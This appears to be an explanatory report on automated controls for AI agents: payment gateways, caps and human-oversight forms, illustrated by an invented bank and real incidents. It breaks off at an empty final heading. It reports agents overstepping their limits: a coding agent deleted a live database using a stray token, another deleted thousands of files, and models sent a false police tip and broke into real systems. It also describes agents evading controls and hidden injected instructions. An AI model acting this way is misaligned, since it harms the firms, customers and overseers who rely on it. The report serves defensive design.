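# Automated risk controls for fast AI systems, and whether an AI may run them

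## What risk controls are and why AI agents strain them

A risk control is anything that prevents, detects or limits harm from a system's actions. Banks, for example, require a second signature on large cheques, limit daily cash-card withdrawals, and reconcile accounts at the end of the day to find unexplained payments. Some of these controls depend on a human pace, since a second signatory can read the cheques only if they arrive slowly enough. Firms are now handing this kind of work to AI agents, which act much faster, and the controls around the agents are becoming automatic too.

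An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as payments, database changes or messages, without a person directing each one. Most agents now entering use have a large language model at their core. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a three-step loop in which the model plans how to make progress on the task, acts through its tools and observes the result, then repeats. The surrounding software, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it.

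AI agents are harder to control than ordinary payment software, which also acts quickly and without a person. One reason, given by Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, is that an engineer can list everything a conventional service might do by reading its code, whereas an agent's model chooses the action and fills in the details at the moment of the call. Their company builds software for governing agents, and they report no measured results, but this point rests on how agents work. Testing before release therefore cannot cover every sequence of actions, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that someone or something has to assess an agent's conduct while it runs.

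The running example is an invented bank whose payment agents read invoices, look up accounts, write to suppliers and send money. Together they take about a million actions a day, of which 288,000 are payments averaging £500 each. That is 200 payments a minute, day and night, worth £100,000 a minute or £144 million a day. The bank is further along in using agents than most real firms. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, the customer-facing agents they found in sectors such as finance did narrow jobs, like extracting data from documents, under strict guardrails. But The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, from June 2026, mentions plans at JPMorgan for agents that run on their own for hours.

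### Before, during and after an action

A control can act before, during or after an action. Before a payment leaves, software can compare it with a limit and refuse it. While an agent works through a batch, a monitor can watch the payments go out and halt the run if the pattern looks wrong. Each payment takes an instant, so the monitor usually steps in between payments. Afterwards, staff can reconcile the accounts, try to recover the money and trace the fault.

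Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish prevention controls, which interrupt the path to a failure, from recovery controls, which detect a failure already under way and limit its consequences. They add assurance, which means checking that the controls work, for instance by slipping known-bad cases into a reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

The timing of a control matters most when nobody can undo the action. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives as examples emails to third parties, financial transactions, changes to live databases and the release of code. It argues that reviewing such actions afterwards is not enough if the harm they might do leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Oswal and Cadeddu write that an authorisation decision that comes after the effect is "not a control but a report". *From Language Models to World-Acting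 Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, makes the same criticism of an agent that asks permission after acting, because the person gets only a notification.

That is right for a single payment but too strict for a stream of payments. Tonight's reconciliation cannot stop this morning's bad payment, but it can stop the same fault from producing more tomorrow, though only if a person or a piece of software acts on what it finds. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that monitoring identifies problems without itself preventing them, so a monitor with no means of stopping the agent is an incomplete control.

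### Rules and AI overseers

A rule-based control applies explicit conditions and gives the same answer to the same input. At the invented bank, a rule might refuse any payment above £10,000 to an account that the bank first saw less than a day ago. Anyone can read the rule, test it with payments of £9,999 and £10,001, and predict how it will treat later ones. A hard limit is a rule that sets a fixed bound no action can pass, whatever the agent or its operator wants. But rules have to cover the right details. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that a network policy that lets an agent use the payments system does not determine which payments it may make.

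An AI overseer is an AI model used as a control to judge the actions of another AI system. The bank might have a second language model read the supplier's invoice, the emails around it and the payment the agent proposes, and judge whether the supplier is owed that money. No rule of manageable length does this. According to The Asian Banker, members of the International Organization of Securities Commissions, the association of securities regulators, are experimenting with a related use called "AI as a judge", in which AI assesses the performance of other AI.

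The overseer can handle a wider range of cases, but it is less predictable. Reid and colleagues warn that a judging model may make correlated errors with the system it judges, or tend to agree with it. A forged invoice that fools the payment agent may also fool the overseer for the same reasons.

A firm can also use AI to write the rules. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a large bank that does so. The Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published it as a consultation report on 10 June 2026. The bank already monitored more than 80 million signals a day from payments and digital banking. It then built an agent to do the work that needs judgement, which is finding new fraud patterns and drafting rules to catch them. The fraud team approves every rule before it takes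 effect, so each new check on payments is a rule that a person has read. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the FSB credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period in 2025. The FSB does not estimate how much losses would have fallen without the agent.

### Six forms of human oversight

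People can stand in several relations to a system like this. The Financial Stability Board lists six common ones and leaves the list open.

| Form | What people do | The FSB's example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision the AI makes | Approving a health insurance claim |
| AI-in-the-loop | Stay in control while AI helps them monitor | Staff respond to alerts that an AI raises |
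| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically, or only where necessary | Staff take over from a chatbot when a customer seems frustrated |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has, set its guardrails and manage its overall impact | None; the form is meant for highly autonomous AI, such as agents |
| Kill switch | Halt or constrain the AI, at once or by degrees | Disabling algorithmic trading |
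| Contestability | Appeal against an AI's output and seek redress | A customer appeals against a loan refusal |

These six controls are a set of options more than a ranking. A kill switch and a right of appeal can accompany any of the other four, and a firm may well want both. Neither does much about money that has already gone. For example, switching off the invented bank's agents stops further payments but doesn't recover earlier ones. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that kill switches and rollbacks will always work on agents, particularly those whose actions are irreversible.

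Which label fits also depends on what counts as the decision. The Asian Banker classes the fraud case as the most hands-on of the six forms because staff approve every rule. But the bank processes millions of payments a day, and the fraud team does not approve them individually. If each payment counts as a decision, the arrangement looks much more like human-in-command. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a "human in the loop" might be setting a goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching a stream of activity or investigating an incident. A firm that claims to have a human in the loop should therefore specify what that person does.

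A firm can also use different forms for different work. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB published final guidance on 15 October 2026 in which it asks for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses. It also asks firms to set risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. Such a condition, fixed in advance, is called an escalation trigger. It lets people command most of the work from a distance and still approve the exceptions one by one.

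### Why people cannot approve every action

Suppose a reviewer at the invented bank needs 30 seconds per payment, which is quick if they open the invoice. At 200 payments a minute, the bank needs 100 people reviewing at all times. It needs almost 350 to approve all million actions. A large bank could hire them, but it would then have little reason to use agents. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the cost of oversight can undermine the core value of an agent, its ability to work autonomously.

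Even with the staff in place, approving single steps is a poor way to find errors. The FSB observes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and can go wrong at any of them. If the agent looks up the wrong supplier early in a task, the payment it proposes much later may look normal. A reviewer who has to approve every tool call may miss the one that matters, and a steady flow of requests wears down attention. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that the burden is heaviest where a task is easy to perform and hard to verify. Payments fit that description well because sending one takes a moment, while checking that the invoice is genuine may take a phone call.

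Agents also run in parallel. Commercial coding agents already start worker agents to handle parts of a task side by side, and a firm can run many copies of one design. One flaw can then repeat identically across all the copies, which Reid and colleagues see as a danger that a human workforce does not pose in the same form. A clerk who misreads a supplier's new invoice format gets only their own invoices wrong, but if the bank's agents all run on a model that misreads it, they all make the mistake on the same morning. A hundred reviewers then each see a few odd payments and miss the pattern.

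Agents also act faster than people can review. The agents send another hundred payments in the 30 seconds that a reviewer spends on one, unless payments have to wait for approval, in which case the whole operation can go no faster than the reviewers. The FSB's consultation report acknowledges that real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions becomes impractical as their use grows.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes that software trace which of an agent's planned actions depend on one another, so that when a person has to approve one action, only those that need its result are suspended. This shortens the waiting but doesn't reduce the number of actions people must review. To reduce that number, Reid and colleagues suggest sorting actions by risk, with automated policy handling those that are low-risk and reversible, and people reviewing those that are high-impact, irreversible or unfamiliar.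 The FSB likewise suggests human approval, or approval by two people, for agents' transactions above a certain value.

Sorting the payments makes human review manageable. If one payment in a hundred goes to a person, the invented bank has 2,880 reviews a day, or 24 hours of work, which three or four people can share. But something has to pick out those 2,880, and no person looks at the other 285,120 before they go out. Most of the protection then depends on the sorting and on the checks on payments that go straight through, and both have to run at the agents' pace.

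Anyone who has to build or judge such a system therefore faces two questions. The first is how controls can keep pace with agents: how quickly they must work, what they should check before an agent acts and while it runs, and how they can stop it. The second is what oversight people still have if some of those controls are themselves AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers, reports that developers of the most advanced models increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and that their human operators may struggle to understand and verify that oversight. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that a monitoring agent is open to the same risks as the agents it monitors. The FSB's consultation report accepts that AI may have to do some of the monitoring, but holds firms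 and individuals ultimately accountable even then. Someone at the bank will have to answer for judgements that one AI system made about another, so it matters what that person can still check.

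## Working out how much time a control has

How long a control can take depends on how fast a fault does harm and how much harm the firm can bear. For a fault that does harm at a steady rate, the sum is simple:

loss ≈ rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

The control delay is the time from the start of a fault to the moment a control halts it. It is the sum of the times spent detecting, deciding and stopping. Detecting ends when a person or program has a sign that something is wrong. Deciding means judging whether the sign is real and what to switch off. Stopping includes waiting for actions already in the queue, since some may go through after the order to halt.

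Suppose a bad update makes the invented bank's agents send every payment to the wrong account. At 200 payments a minute, the bank loses £100,000 a minute. If staff need 30 minutes to notice the fault, trace it and shut the agents down, the loss is £3 million. An automatic control that does the same in six seconds limits the loss to £10,000, or 20 payments.

The longest delay a firm can tolerate is the loss it can tolerate divided by the rate of harm. If the bank's managers decide that no single fault should cost more than £50,000, the fault has to be detected and stopped within 30 seconds. Stopping might take five seconds and an automatic decision one, which leaves the software 24 seconds to recognise the fault from the first 80 payments. That is demanding but plausible, since EU law requires trading firms' monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds.

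The £50,000 equals 100 bad payments, however fast the agents work. If the bank doubles its number of agents, it reaches the hundredth bad payment in 15 seconds. A control that was quick enough can therefore become too slow without anyone changing it.

### When harm does not build up steadily

Some harm is complete as soon as the agent acts. If an agent emails the bank's customer list to a stranger, nobody can recall the email, and halting the agent a second later doesn't protect those customers. The tolerable delay is zero, so the control has to come before the action.

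Other harm speeds up. Say one agent saves a wrong account number in a record that other agents copy from. At first the error affects one payment in 64, which costs the bank about £1,560 a minute, and the share doubles every five minutes. For a starting rate r, a doubling time d and a control delay T, the loss is:

loss = (r × d ÷ 0.693) × (2^(T/d) − 1)

After 30 minutes, the error affects every payment and the bank has lost about £710,000. The simple formula, applied to the starting rate, gives a loss of £47,000. It also implies that the loss takes 32 minutes to reach £50,000, when it actually takes about 12. By that estimate, staff who respond in 30 minutes would be just quick enough to keep the loss below £50,000, but they would actually be about 18 minutes too late.

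A third difficulty is that losses can keep growing after a system is stopped. A trading firm that halts its software still owns whatever the software bought, and has to sell it at whatever price the market offers. This happened in the best-known failure of an automated trading system.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its non-AI trading software cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

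The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The program still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to determine when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the program and didn't test Power Peg again. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its on-off setting. A technician didn't install the code on one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check the work.

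When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. Over about 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short another $3.15 billion by mistake.

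From 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the program and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so the staff had 89 minutes to find the missed server before it could do any harm. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and the staff generally did not read them.

After the opening, senior staff saw that something was wrong as a large position built up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop trading. Its monitoring screen raised no alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. The screen also lagged in heavy trading. The account collected trades from several sources, so it was hard to tell where they came from.

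Knight's staff therefore seem to have spent much of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technology team looked for the cause while the program went on trading. At one point the team tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which switched on Power Peg there as well. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. With such guidance, staff could have disconnected the system before looking for the cause.

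Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to around $51 million, and stopping after six seconds to about $1 million. The real savings would probably have been larger. The fault ran on fewer servers before the failed repair, so Knight probably lost less per minute early on. A smaller position is also easier to sell without moving the price. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

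Knight's own $2 million limit would have been enough if it could have halted orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit in about a second. Even at a tenth of that pace, an automatic stop would have come within ten seconds.

Knight's case also shows that the formula should use the fastest rate of harm the system allows. On a normal day 212 orders would have been a trivial number, and a risk manager who planned around normal volumes would have thought there was plenty of time. If the invented bank's payment system would accept 2,000 payments a minute from agents stuck in a loop, its control would have three seconds to act instead of 30.

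### Data lost in seconds

AI agents have since caused fast failures too. On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, an American company whose software handles bookings for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent did this with a single request to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

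According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* reports that he did not know it also allowed deletions. Railway's system did not require confirmation before the deletion.

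The deletion took nine seconds. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which was quick for a person but too late to stop it. Even a much faster monitor might not have stopped it, because the agent needed only one request and Railway's system was already carrying it out.

The backups were on the same volume as the database, so the deletion left PocketOS with a copy three months old, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Some rental firms could not find bookings for customers who had come to collect their cars. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could restore the data. Financial Express adds that Crane later confirmed the data had been recovered, though nobody at PocketOS could have counted on that when the deletion happened.

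A second case left more time to intervene. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,000 of a developer's files. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes the deletion as alleged. The average over those 103 seconds is about 466 files a second. At that rate, a developer who was watching and took ten seconds to react would have lost about 4,700 files and kept more than 43,000. Software that reacted in one second would have saved all but about 470.

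Security Boulevard's *Controlling AI Agents*, an opinion piece without data, argues that detection comes too late for agents because the action is over by the time an alert goes out. This fits PocketOS, where one action did all the damage, but not the case of the 48,000 files, where an alert after the first hundred deletions could have saved almost all of them.

### Faults that nobody notices

A fast stop is useless until something detects the fault. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases where the company's models did things on real websites that they should not have done. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

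The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes its instructions, which barred it from logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Software that enforced those instructions to the letter might well have flagged nothing.

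The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic judges that all the cases in the report had minimal real-world impact. In this case, the harm was small because the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. That was partly luck, since the company's controls did nothing to limit the harm during those 72 days.

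In Anthropic's earlier incidents, too, detection took much longer than stopping. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models being tested for hacking skills had broken into other organisations' real systems. It began reviewing its records on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day, but the earliest of the three incidents it had found dated from April. An instant stop would have cut at most a day from a control delay of about three months.

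Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company used an AI agent to search for the records relevant to that review, about 141,000 of them, and that the search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident in those tests, dating from January. It then widened the search to 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no further cases as serious. A firm can therefore search a huge volume of past activity, but here the search came months after the harm.

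Anthropic has since tried to detect problems earlier. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a model trained to sort actions into categories, that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that, after the website cases, the company also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

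At the invented bank, a small fault that goes unnoticed could cost more than a total failure. If the agents misdirect one payment in a thousand, the bank loses only £100 a minute. Over 72 days that comes to about £10.4 million, more than three times the cost of the total failure that staff stopped in half an hour. Detecting the small fault sooner would save far more than speeding up the rest of the response, because cutting that from 30 minutes to six seconds saves only £2,990. Unpaid suppliers would probably complain within a few weeks, so the bank should at least have someone count the complaints.

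A control can gain time by acting on a trend before it reaches a limit. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) propose software that scores how safely an agent is operating, fits a straight line to recent scores and estimates when the agent will cross a limit. Suppose the bank has £20,000 of payments that it cannot match to an invoice, and the total is rising by £10,000 a minute towards a limit of £50,000. It will reach the limit in three minutes. Staff who need 30 minutes to respond would be too late, so an automatic control should take over now.

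Marín and Chaudhary have not yet measured how well their method predicts real failures. The method also needs a problem that builds up over time, such as a backlog of unmatched payments, because a single event, such as one false police tip, gives no trend.

### Sorting actions by speed and reversibility

A firm can sort its agents' actions by how quickly they do harm and whether anyone can undo it. If a single wrong action can do more harm than the firm will tolerate, and nobody can reliably reverse it, the check has to come before the action. Otherwise, the firm works out how long its agents, acting as fast as they can, would take to do the most harm it will tolerate, and compares that with how long its staff take to respond.

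The table shows this calculation for the invented bank, with a tolerable loss of £50,000 and staff who respond in 30 minutes. The costs are illustrative, and the rates are the fastest the bank's systems allow.

| Wrong action | Rate of harm | Can the bank undo it? | Time to lose £50,000 | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing an invoice under the wrong heading | 200 a minute at 10p each to correct | Yes, from the log | About 42 hours | Staff review at the end of the day |
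| Emailing a supplier the wrong information | 100 a minute at £10 each to put right | No, but it can send a correction | 50 minutes | An automatic alert, then a person |
| Sending an ordinary payment to the wrong account | 200 a minute at £500 each | Sometimes | 30 seconds | An automatic stop |
| Sending a payment of more than £50,000 to the wrong account | All at once | Sometimes | One payment | A person approves it first |
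| Deleting the supplier database | All at once | Only from a separate backup | One action | Software blocks it, or a person approves it first |

People can therefore handle both ends of the table. Misfiled invoices can wait for someone to correct them because the harm is slow and easy to repair. Very large payments can wait for approval because they are rare, and a supplier who is owed £60,000 will usually accept another half hour's delay. Ordinary payments are harder, because there are too many for people to approve and they go through too quickly for people to stop.

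Sorting actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from several actions combined. Marín and Chaudhary give the example of five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination. Each looks normal, but together they may be an attempt to stay below a reporting threshold. The bank should therefore apply its tolerance to the total going to each account as well as to each payment.

A firm can also move an action to a safer row. PocketOS would have faced a much smaller problem if its latest backups had been on a separate volume that the agent's token could not reach. If the invented bank holds ordinary payments for 40 minutes before releasing them, staff who respond within 30 minutes can cancel the bad ones before any money leaves. Suppliers then wait longer to be paid, which may be acceptable for monthly invoices but not for urgent ones.

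The bank should measure its staff's response time as carefully as the rate of harm, using unannounced drills, including at night, and plan around the slow results. If the person on call takes an hour to stop wrong emails to suppliers at 3 a.m., the emails will have cost £60,000. The bank could then let software stop the emails at night, or halve the rate at which agents can send them, which would give that person 100 minutes to stop them.

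## Setting limits that are checked before each action

An automatic stop takes effect only after some bad payments have gone out, because a monitor detects the fault from those payments. A check before each action can block the first bad payment.

### How a check works

At the invented bank, agents do not send money themselves. They send requests to a separate program, the gateway, which holds the only credentials for the payment system. Suppose an agent asks to pay a supplier £620 for an invoice. The gateway handles the request in five steps:

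1. It identifies the agent from the credentials on the network connection. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that if a gateway relies on a name inside the request, the agent can choose whose permissions it uses.
2. It looks up what that agent may do. If no permission covers the request, the gateway refuses it.
3. It compares the amount, the account and the invoice number with the limits for a single payment.
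4. It adds the £620 to running totals for the supplier, the agent and the whole bank, and compares those with their caps.
5. It allows the payment, refuses it or escalates it to a person, and records the decision.

The gateway has to update the totals before it handles the next request. Suppose £1,000 remains under a cap and ten agents each request a £500 payment at the same moment. If the gateway compares all ten requests with the old total, it allows them all and exceeds the cap by £4,000.

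The bank can also use refusals to find where its permissions are incomplete. Oswal and Cadeddu's software lists the kinds of action that agents attempted without a permission, so staff can decide whether to add one. It lists each kind only once, because an agent may retry endlessly after a refusal and would otherwise fill the list.

The gateway has to be outside the agent, because an agent can ignore or get round controls that it runs itself. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that an instruction makes a bad action less likely but doesn't prevent it. If the bank writes "never pay more than £10,000" in the agent's instructions, the agent may misread it, or an attacker may hide contrary instructions in an email that the agent reads. Checks in the agent's own code are stronger than instructions, but an agent that can write code may be able to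 bypass them. Oswal and Cadeddu add that one fault can disable both the agent and a check inside it, and that the same team can change both.

Even an external check fails if the agent has a way around it, such as the stray token that PocketOS's agent found. Kaptein and colleagues therefore distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent asks for a decision but could act without one, from enforced compliance, where no action can run without a decision. Only enforced compliance gives a guarantee. If agents can write and run code, the bank has to confine that code as well.

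### Permissions and caps

Least privilege means giving each agent only the permissions its task needs. An agent that reads invoices needs access to the inbox but not to the payment system, and an agent that makes payments does not need permission to change suppliers' account numbers.

An agent's permissions can also vary with circumstances. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) describes a scheme from Santander's AI laboratory that separates what an agent is able to do from what it currently has authority to do. The agent takes some actions alone and escalates others for approval, while a third group is forbidden even with approval. Violations can reduce an agent's authority immediately, but only people can increase it, however well the agent has behaved.

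Caps limit how much an agent may do with its permissions. A value cap stops any single payment above, say, £10,000. A cumulative cap limits the total that the bank pays each supplier in a day, which catches large payments split into small ones. A rate limit caps the number of actions in a period, which stops an agent stuck in a loop even if each payment is tiny.

Dual authorisation requires two approvals and suits rare and serious actions such as raising one of the caps. The two approvers should be independent, which rules out a second agent running on the same model.

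Suppose a bank normally pays out £100,000 a minute, its busiest minutes reach £140,000, and it caps the total for each clock minute at £150,000. A fault then makes the agents pay every invoice twice, so £200,000 goes out each minute. If the fault starts at the beginning of a minute, the cap stops payments after 45 seconds. By then the bank has paid £75,000 by mistake, which is more than the £50,000 its managers will tolerate. If the fault starts just after the middle of a minute, the count resets before it reaches the cap. Payments then stop about 75 seconds after the fault starts, when the bank has paid about £125,000 by mistake.

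A cap on the total paid in the most recent 60 seconds works better. That total is already £100,000 when the fault starts and rises by £100,000 a minute, so it reaches the £150,000 cap after 30 seconds, when the loss is £50,000. The cap must also stop all payments until someone has dealt with the fault. If it only refuses payments above the limit, the bank keeps paying out £150,000 a minute and loses £75,000 of that each minute.

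The cap never trips if the agents send the normal volume of payments to the wrong accounts, because the total stays at £100,000 a minute. The bank needs a rule about destinations to catch that fault. The gateway can compare each account number with a list of suppliers' accounts that agents cannot edit, and refuse any payment that does not match. A rule against paying the same invoice twice would stop the doubled payments at the first duplicate, well before the cap trips.

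### What trading firms have to check

Financial regulators already require checks like these. The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010 to limit the losses that brokers could face from having, or giving customers, direct access to a market (Federal Register, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, 2010).

The Code of Federal Regulations rule *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to reject an order if it would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders of an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. These financial checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot loosen those on its own orders. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. The SEC found that Knight Capital broke this rule in 2012, partly because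 its $2 million limit could not stop orders.

The EU's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*. Its chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems* lists the checks a firm must run before an order reaches the market. The table compares the main American and European checks with rules that the invented bank might use.

| What the check stops | Where regulators require it | Equivalent for payment agents |
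|---|---|---|
| A price outside a set range | US and EU | An amount that differs from the invoice |
| An unusually large order | US and EU | A payment above £10,000 |
| Orders that would breach the firm's overall risk limits | US and EU | More than £50,000 in a day to one supplier |
| An apparent duplicate | US | A second payment for the same invoice |
| Too many messages | EU | More than 20 requests a minute from one agent |
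| Too many repeats of one trading strategy | EU | More than ten payments an hour from one agent to one account |

Under the EU's limit on repeats, a trading system must switch off once a strategy has run a set number of times, and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Firms must also set limits on the price, value and number of orders before they deploy a trading algorithm. The bank could likewise give a new agent low caps and raise them as it gains experience with the agent.

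EU firms may make exceptions for blocked orders, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated person authorise it.

The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), confirms the same checks in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. Trading software often slices a large order into small ones, and ESMA expects firms to check the original order, each slice and the running total of the slices. Without the check on the running total, a program stuck in a loop could keep sending slices that each pass their own check.

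A firm can have all these checks and still set them badly. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, from the American brokerage industry's own regulator, describes firms that set limits that were unreasonable for their type of business or could not show why their limits were reasonable. Others relied on several separate systems without considering them together. FINRA recommends returning any temporarily raised limit to its original value. Software can do this automatically.

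### Citigroup's 711 warnings

An error at Citigroup's London trading firm shows that a check's effectiveness depends heavily on whether people can dismiss it. On 2 May 2022 a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the value into the box for the number of units, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

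Citigroup's order system had soft blocks, which a trader could dismiss, and hard blocks, which a trader could not. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) records that the order set off 711 alerts, of which 65 were hard blocks. The system listed all the alerts in one pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader could dismiss the 646 soft blocks without scrolling down, and did so. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. Another window then showed the total value of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

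Automatic controls in the next system stopped most of the remainder. They blocked $7 billion immediately and suspended orders worth another $163 billion as the system began to sell the shares in small batches. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order, 14 minutes after placing it. Two teams had received automatic alerts, but neither warned the trader. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

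The soft blocks stopped nothing, and the hard blocks stopped more than half of the order before it reached the next system. A hard block on the order's total value would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none.

A limit on each part of an order does not replace a limit on the whole order. London had a hard limit of $2 billion on each company's shares, but the mistaken order averaged about $1.3 billion per company, so a large part of it was under that limit. The trader's intended order averaged only about $166,000 per company. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million, which would still allow an order of up to $87 billion across 349 companies.

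Warnings probably protect even less against an AI agent's mistakes. ESMA suggests making traders re-enter an order's details before they can dismiss a soft block. That gives a person a chance to notice an extra zero, but an agent can resend the same details instantly. ESMA does not consider a block hard if the trading desk can override it or a trader can avoid it by splitting the order. The bank can likewise check whether an agent can change its gateway's limits, dismiss them or split a payment to avoid them.

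### Harm that appears only in a sequence

Some harm comes from a combination of actions that are each acceptable. For example, one of the bank's agents may be allowed to read suppliers' bank details and to email people outside the bank. If it reads the details and then sends an email, it may be leaking them. A check of only the email's recipient, or only the permission to read the data, cannot catch this.

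Kaptein and colleagues propose a general form for rules that can. They define a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity, along with facts such as its registered purpose. P is its path, the steps it has already taken in the task. The proposed next action is s\*, and Σ is the organisation's shared state, which records relevant facts about all its agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the policy. The same inputs always give the same result, so an auditor can later reproduce the decision.

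Ordinary permissions are a simple case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and always gives 0 or 1. To prevent leaks, Kaptein and colleagues suggest a policy that also uses the path. When an agent tries to send something outside the organisation, the policy divides the highest sensitivity rating of the data the agent has read by the maximum possible rating. An email scores 0.8 if the highest rating was 4 out of 5, and 0 if the agent has read only data rated 0. The gateway can store the highest rating so far, so it does not need to reread the whole path each time.

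Some sequences involve several agents. One agent might change a supplier's account number and another pay the next invoice into the new account, so neither agent's path contains both steps. If the shared state records the change, the gateway can hold the payment until someone has confirmed the new number with the supplier. This works only if the record is up to date. Kaptein and colleagues describe software from Kyvvu, where two of them work, that updates its shared state with a short delay, and they acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents act at once.

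When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores into one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × …

Two policies that score 0.2 and 0.5 give a combined score of 0.6. The firm decides which scores let an action pass, which pause it and which block it. But 20 policies that each score 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64, so the gateway might block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula also treats the policies as independent, so two policies that respond to the same danger count it twice.

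The scores are not yet true probabilities. To calibrate them, a firm would need a large record of agents' actions with the violations labelled, and Kaptein and colleagues say that such records do not yet exist at the necessary scale. However, they expect most useful policies to give a plain yes or no, which avoids the problem. They advise firms to run a new policy without enforcing it at first, to see how much legitimate work it would block. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

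Path-based rules also have gaps. If an agent writes a script and runs it as one step, the gateway checks only one action, even if the script performs many. An agent that learned the thresholds could also plan a series of steps that each scored low. Kaptein and colleagues considered this unlikely for the agents of early 2026, but called their assumption fragile.

### Speed and failure

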